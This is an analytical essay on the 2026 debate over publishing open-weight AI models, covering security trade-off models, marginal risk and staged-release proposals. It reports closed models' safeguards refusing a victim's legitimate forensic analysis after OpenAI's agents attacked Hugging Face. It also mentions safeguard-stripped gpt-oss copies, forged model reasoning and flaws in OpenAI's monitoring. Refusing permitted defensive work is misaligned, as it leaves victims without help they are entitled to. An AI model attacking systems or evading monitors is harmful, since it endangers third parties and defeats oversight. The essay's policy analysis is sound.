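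The downloaded copies themselves stayed as they were, and their owners could go on altering them. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel noted in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

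## The dispute over open weights and the security trade-off

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 started a public argument about whether the United States should restrict open-weight models. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese ones. On 24 July, Jensen Huang of Nvidia used his first post on X to share an open letter against restrictions, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied three days later. Both men oppose a blanket ban, but they disagree about whether defenders gain more than attackers when anyone can study and use a powerful model.

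### The letter and the reply

More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which gives the letter's full text. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, security companies such as CrowdStrike, and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

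Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a start-up build on an advanced model without training one, and make it harder for a supplier to lock customers in. They also argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They say closed models aren't safe by default, because thieves can breach them, they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that altered versions are hard to trace. They ask the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give researchers and start-ups more computing power.

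The flaws METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's monitoring that summer support the claim about hidden failures, though publishing the weights would not have exposed those flaws.

In a reply that Anthropic published, Amodei says the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, a danger that does not depend on whether the weights are public. His second worry is misuse, for which he thinks open-weight models can be riskier than closed ones. But he points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

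He proposes three other measures for the United States: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's), and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt from testing.

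Amodei rejects the idea that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and thinks it at least as likely to favour attackers. In his example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. Those tests would answer only part of his question, because they can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how quickly a country would distribute a vaccine.

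### What each side has to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so more downloadable models mean more customers. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, so companies running open-weight models could become more important buyers. Replit, which sells software built on other companies' models, also signed. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could put some welcome pressure on prices.

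OpenAI's position is less clear. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but OpenAI then signed the letter. It has released open-weight models of its own, and Forlini suggests that it may also fear that officials will decide which models a company can offer.

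Because Anthropic would gain from rules that slowed its open competitors, critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Amodei's other two measures would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. But Anthropic has also supported rules that would burden it, endorsing a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and public reports on the findings. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

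These interests explain why the companies care, but they don't determine who is right. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as two largely independent questions. Swire, a law professor, was writing about software, but the distinction applies here too. Nvidia would sell more chips if open weights spread, whether or not open weights make anyone safer.

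### Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

Programmers had the same argument about source code decades ago. Supporters of open source said many readers would find and fix the bugs, and opponents said attackers would read the code too. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that under ideal assumptions the two effects cancel out.

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson starts with a program that has been tested for t hours, with each bug fixed once found. Testers find the easy bugs first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard to find. Standard models of software testing imply that the chance of the next test exposing a flaw is then about K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality.

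Suppose the makers now hide the source code, and this makes every bug λ times harder to find. An attacker's chance of success falls by a factor of λ. But if the testers had to work without the code as well, their t hours were worth only t/λ, and they left more bugs behind. The attacker's chance is therefore

K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t

which is what it would have been with the code open.

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* lists the strong assumptions that its equivalence result needs. Bugs must be numerous, independent of one another and found at random, and the makers must fix each one immediately. Anderson didn't think real systems were like this. He wanted people to stop arguing about openness in general and look at which assumption fails in a particular case.

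Slow repair is one common failure. According to an older study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software only the eighth time someone reported them. When he wrote the later paper, most network attacks used published flaws for which a repair already existed.

Attackers can also have an advantage because they need only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours to find. An attacker would find one of them in about a thousand hours. A defender who worked for a million hours would have about a one in a thousand chance of having found that particular bug.

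Other departures from the ideal favour openness. Anderson notes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who attack a finished product because they want to. The outsiders who extracted training data from ChatGPT and the contestants who forged gpt-oss's reasoning illustrate why a developer should want strangers to test its models.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that disclosure improves security when it helps defenders a lot and tells attackers little they couldn't easily learn, and worsens it when the reverse is true. He thought the computer scientists' maxim that there is no security through obscurity and the military maxim that loose lips sink ships could not both be right in general.

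Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains that one of Swire's variables is how much an attacker learns from each attack. A burglar who sets off a hidden alarm may never get a second try, so hiding the alarm makes sense. Someone who owns a copy of a program can attack it ten thousand times at home and learn something each time, so its secrets don't stay hidden for long.

Swire's test gives clear answers for some things a developer might publish. A description of how the developer tested a model helps other scientists but helps attackers little. A working jailbreak for an unrepaired model helps attackers far more than it helps scientists. Weights help both groups a great deal, so the test doesn't settle whether to publish them. Publishing a browser's source code helps people find flaws in that browser, but publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking also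 gives them a tool for finding flaws in everyone else's software.

### What happens after someone finds the flaw

Suppose that a program has 100,000 copies in use for five years and contains one serious flaw. Attackers would find it in 30 months on average and defenders in 10. Attackers therefore find it at a rate of a = 1/30 per month and defenders at a rate of d = 1/10, and the chance that attackers are first is

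a/(a + d) = 25 per cent

If openness makes both sides ten times faster, attackers still have a 25 per cent chance of being first, but the first discovery by either side comes after about three weeks on average instead of seven and a half months.

Whether this is good depends on how many copies get the repair. If attackers find the flaw first, they can attack every copy until defenders also find it and publish a repair. But every attacker can then learn from the repair where the flaw was, so any copy that isn't updated stays exposed for the rest of the five years. The table measures exposure in copy-months. One copy-month is one copy that attackers can break into for one month.

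| Share of copies repaired | Slow discovery | Discovery ten times faster | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500,000 | 320,000 | 36% less exposure |
| 30% | 3,750,000 | 4,155,000 | 11% more exposure |

For the first figure, attackers have a 25 per cent chance of a lead averaging ten months, which exposes 100,000 copies for an average of 2.5 months, or 250,000 copy-months. The 5,000 copies that nobody repairs stay exposed for the remaining 50 months, which adds another 250,000.

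In this model, speeding up discovery for both sides helps only if the share of copies left unrepaired is smaller than the attackers' chance of finding the flaw first, which here is 25 per cent. If 95 per cent of copies are repaired, faster discovery helps because it shortens the attackers' lead. If only 30 per cent are repaired, it does harm because the other 70,000 copies become easy targets nine months earlier.

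The model leaves out a lot. It treats a hospital's copy of the software as no more important than a hobbyist's, and assumes that owners who update do so immediately. It also assumes that openness speeds up attackers and defenders equally, which is the point Huang's allies and Amodei disagree about. Finally, it includes only one flaw, whereas a powerful AI model might find thousands in a month, faster than the software's maintainers could fix them.

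Open-weight models are only partly comparable to open-source software. One reason is that the people who matter most for security, those who want to misuse a downloaded model, will keep the old version, so almost none of their copies will be repaired. The extra scrutiny that open weights attract is still valuable, but much of the benefit goes to closed models and the developer's next release.

The same reasoning applies to the software that AI models attack. Many browsers update automatically, while a factory may run old machines for years because it can't afford to stop them. A freely available model that speeds up the discovery of flaws could make browsers safer and factories less safe. Amodei's biological example is worse because nobody can quickly repair a population's immunity.

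### Marginal risk when models get stronger

Releasing a model adds little harm if attackers could already do the same things without it, even if the model helps them more than it helps defenders. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out six steps for estimating this added harm, or marginal risk. To assess whether open models worsen email fraud, an analyst would first specify who commits the fraud and how. She would then estimate how much of it happens without open models, and how well existing defences such as spam filters work. Next she would look for evidence that open models add to the problem, and assess how easily the defences could adapt. Finally, she would state her assumptions and how uncertain she was.

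"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) applied its framework to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that existing research was insufficient to describe the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to that of existing technology. It also found that studies disagreed partly because each had covered only some of the framework's steps. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar view of the evidence later that year. These findings don't show that the marginal risk is low, because a study that never measured what people could do with a search engine can't establish whether a model adds a little risk or a lot.

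People drew different conclusions from this lack of evidence. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless they have strong evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. It argues that if governments don't permit these models, every business will have to rent its AI from a few large companies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

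The first argument relied partly on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. For hacking, that claim held for about eight months, until Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had written working attacks on newly discovered flaws without human guidance. Mythos Preview was a closed model, but open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones at hacking within months. The worry about dependence on a few companies remains reasonable, and the AI Frontiers article accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release, which is close to what Amodei wants.

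Stronger models also make it harder to choose the baseline. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, an American start-up, assessed its models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. Even these versions gave an attacker no more help than existing open-weight models, so it published the weights. Thinking Machines says it needed to check more than raw ability, because a model that is easier to use or customise could spread an existing danger to more people. It expects the results of such assessments to change as its models approach the frontier.

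A developer whose model is slightly weaker than the best open-weight one can say that attackers already have something better. That argument could abruptly stop working if the developer's next model is the first downloadable one to match Mythos Preview, because there would be no open-weight equivalent to point to. Mythos Preview itself would be the wrong baseline, because a closed model with filters and account checks doesn't offer an attacker the same help. The difference between a model's behaviour with and without safeguards also tends to grow with the model's size, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai.

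Tse and colleagues recommend the most testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. This saves small developers from pointless work, but on its own it would be a poor rule, because a model could be far behind the frontier in 2027 and still be able to break into a power company's network. Their framework partly addresses this by also setting absolute limits for particular dangers and by having developers check regularly whether small increases have added up to a large one.

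### When closed models refused to help Hugging Face

The best recent example of defenders using open weights is Hugging Face's response to an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The company's staff wanted AI help to work out what the intruders had done, which meant taking apart hostile code. CBS News reported that the safeguards on advanced closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable blocked this work because they misclassified it as an attack. The Manhattan Institute says the company finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers.

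GLM-5.2 was weaker than the best closed models, but it was available and good enough for the work. A victim that runs a model on its own machines also doesn't have to send records of the break-in to another company. In this case, the maker of one leading closed model turned out to be the source of the attack.

GLM-5.2 was useful in the investigation partly because it didn't refuse technical work that looks like hacking, and an attacker would value it for the same reason. One investigation can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models overall. This one also took place after the break-in, so it provides little evidence about whether open models prevent attacks.

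Closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and giving them versions with fewer refusals. Anthropic did something similar when it gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview. But a company that never expected an attack won't have been approved, and it can't wait a week for approval while intruders are in its network. Until developers can grant access within hours, defenders have good reason to keep a capable open-weight model downloaded and ready to use.

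Defenders also alter models for their own purposes. According to Thinking Machines, the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. A developer can allow fine-tuning on its own servers, but defenders then depend on its permission and prices. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

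### Between a closed model and a public download

Developers don't have to choose between a chat window and a public download. The table compares four options in between, which they can combine.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | Examine or retrain the model on the developer's servers | Monitor, limit and end access | The developer can refuse awkward requests |
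| Weights for vetted researchers | Run and alter their own copies | Enforce contracts with known recipients | One leaked copy can become a public release |
| Delayed release | Use the model early if they are approved defenders, or download it later | Fix problems or cancel until the release date | Defenders may not finish their repairs in time |
| Capability thresholds | Download any model below a set level of danger | Keep control of models above that level | Somebody has to set the level and test altered versions |

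Supervised access lets the provider keep the most control. Thinking Machines includes in this category hosted fine-tuning, where users retrain a model that stays on the provider's servers. It says this captures most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider watch for abuse and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this option. Hosted fine-tuning works well for a business that wants a customised model, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face if the provider's rules had blocked the investigation.

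Giving weights to vetted researchers lets them do much deeper safety research without asking permission for each experiment. It makes sense for laboratories with good security, but every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. To avoid this risk, *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release "analog" models, at most a small fraction of the size of their best ones, after a set delay. The proposal relies on evidence that findings from small models carry over to large ones. Small models would be useful for inventing new tests, but they couldn't be used to measure how dangerous the large model was.

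A delay can break the symmetry in Anderson's argument, because it speeds up defenders while attackers have to wait. In the invented example, defenders with the new model would find the flaw in one month on average. If they had it two weeks before everyone else, the chance that they would find the flaw before the release would be

1 − e^−0.5 ≈ 39 per cent

and three months would raise this to 95 per cent. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was better than nothing, but finding a flaw is only the start, and two weeks is very little time to get a repair onto old machines. A delay also helps much less if attackers can already download something as good.

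Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages rather than on a fixed date. It would begin with monitored access for a few defenders, widen access as the evidence allows, and publish the weights only if the model and the people who must defend against it are ready. This is the most sensible of the 2026 plans because a bad result at any stage can stop the release. But the company hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, and without such criteria a developer under commercial pressure could decide that the evidence was good enough.

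The Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, the laboratories would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. This would give businesses an alternative to Chinese models. But a schedule puts pressure on evaluators to finish on time, and the institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

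Tse and colleagues propose that developers sort their models into three zones: green models can go to everyone, yellow ones get a staged or restricted release, and red ones stay unpublished. They rightly judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning, and set lower capability limits for open weights than for hosted models. The zones also depend on how much harm a society can absorb, which is difficult to apply to open weights because people will download them in countries with strong defences and in countries with almost none. Developers also have an obvious interest in how they classify their own models.

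Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give the decision to independent evaluation bodies. These bodies would score each system on its capability, autonomy, the field it is for, and its intended use and safety record, and the most worrying score would determine its tier. Models for learning could have open weights, but nobody could publish the weights of a frontier model. This ban is clear and hard to evade, but it would apply even to a frontier model that tests found safe. A rule that depended on test results would fit the uncertainty better. Özcan and colleagues propose one, under which developers may publish weights once there is credible evidence that they can control the risks.

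A tester outside the developer could make such a rule credible. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for this purpose, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become binding. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rightly argues that any government programme should cover a model whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights.

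An American rule would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, however. If they published equally capable weights, attackers everywhere could download them, and American developers would lose customers for little gain in safety. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because it would be in danger too. Z.ai helped write a risk framework, which suggests that some Chinese developers are open to the idea, though a voluntary document falls well short of a shared requirement.

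American policy was moving in a different direction by the end of the year. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report from November, quotes a White House official who described "strong support" for open-weight models. The administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Those measures might protect American users from a flawed or manipulated model, but they would not stop an attacker who downloads the same weights.
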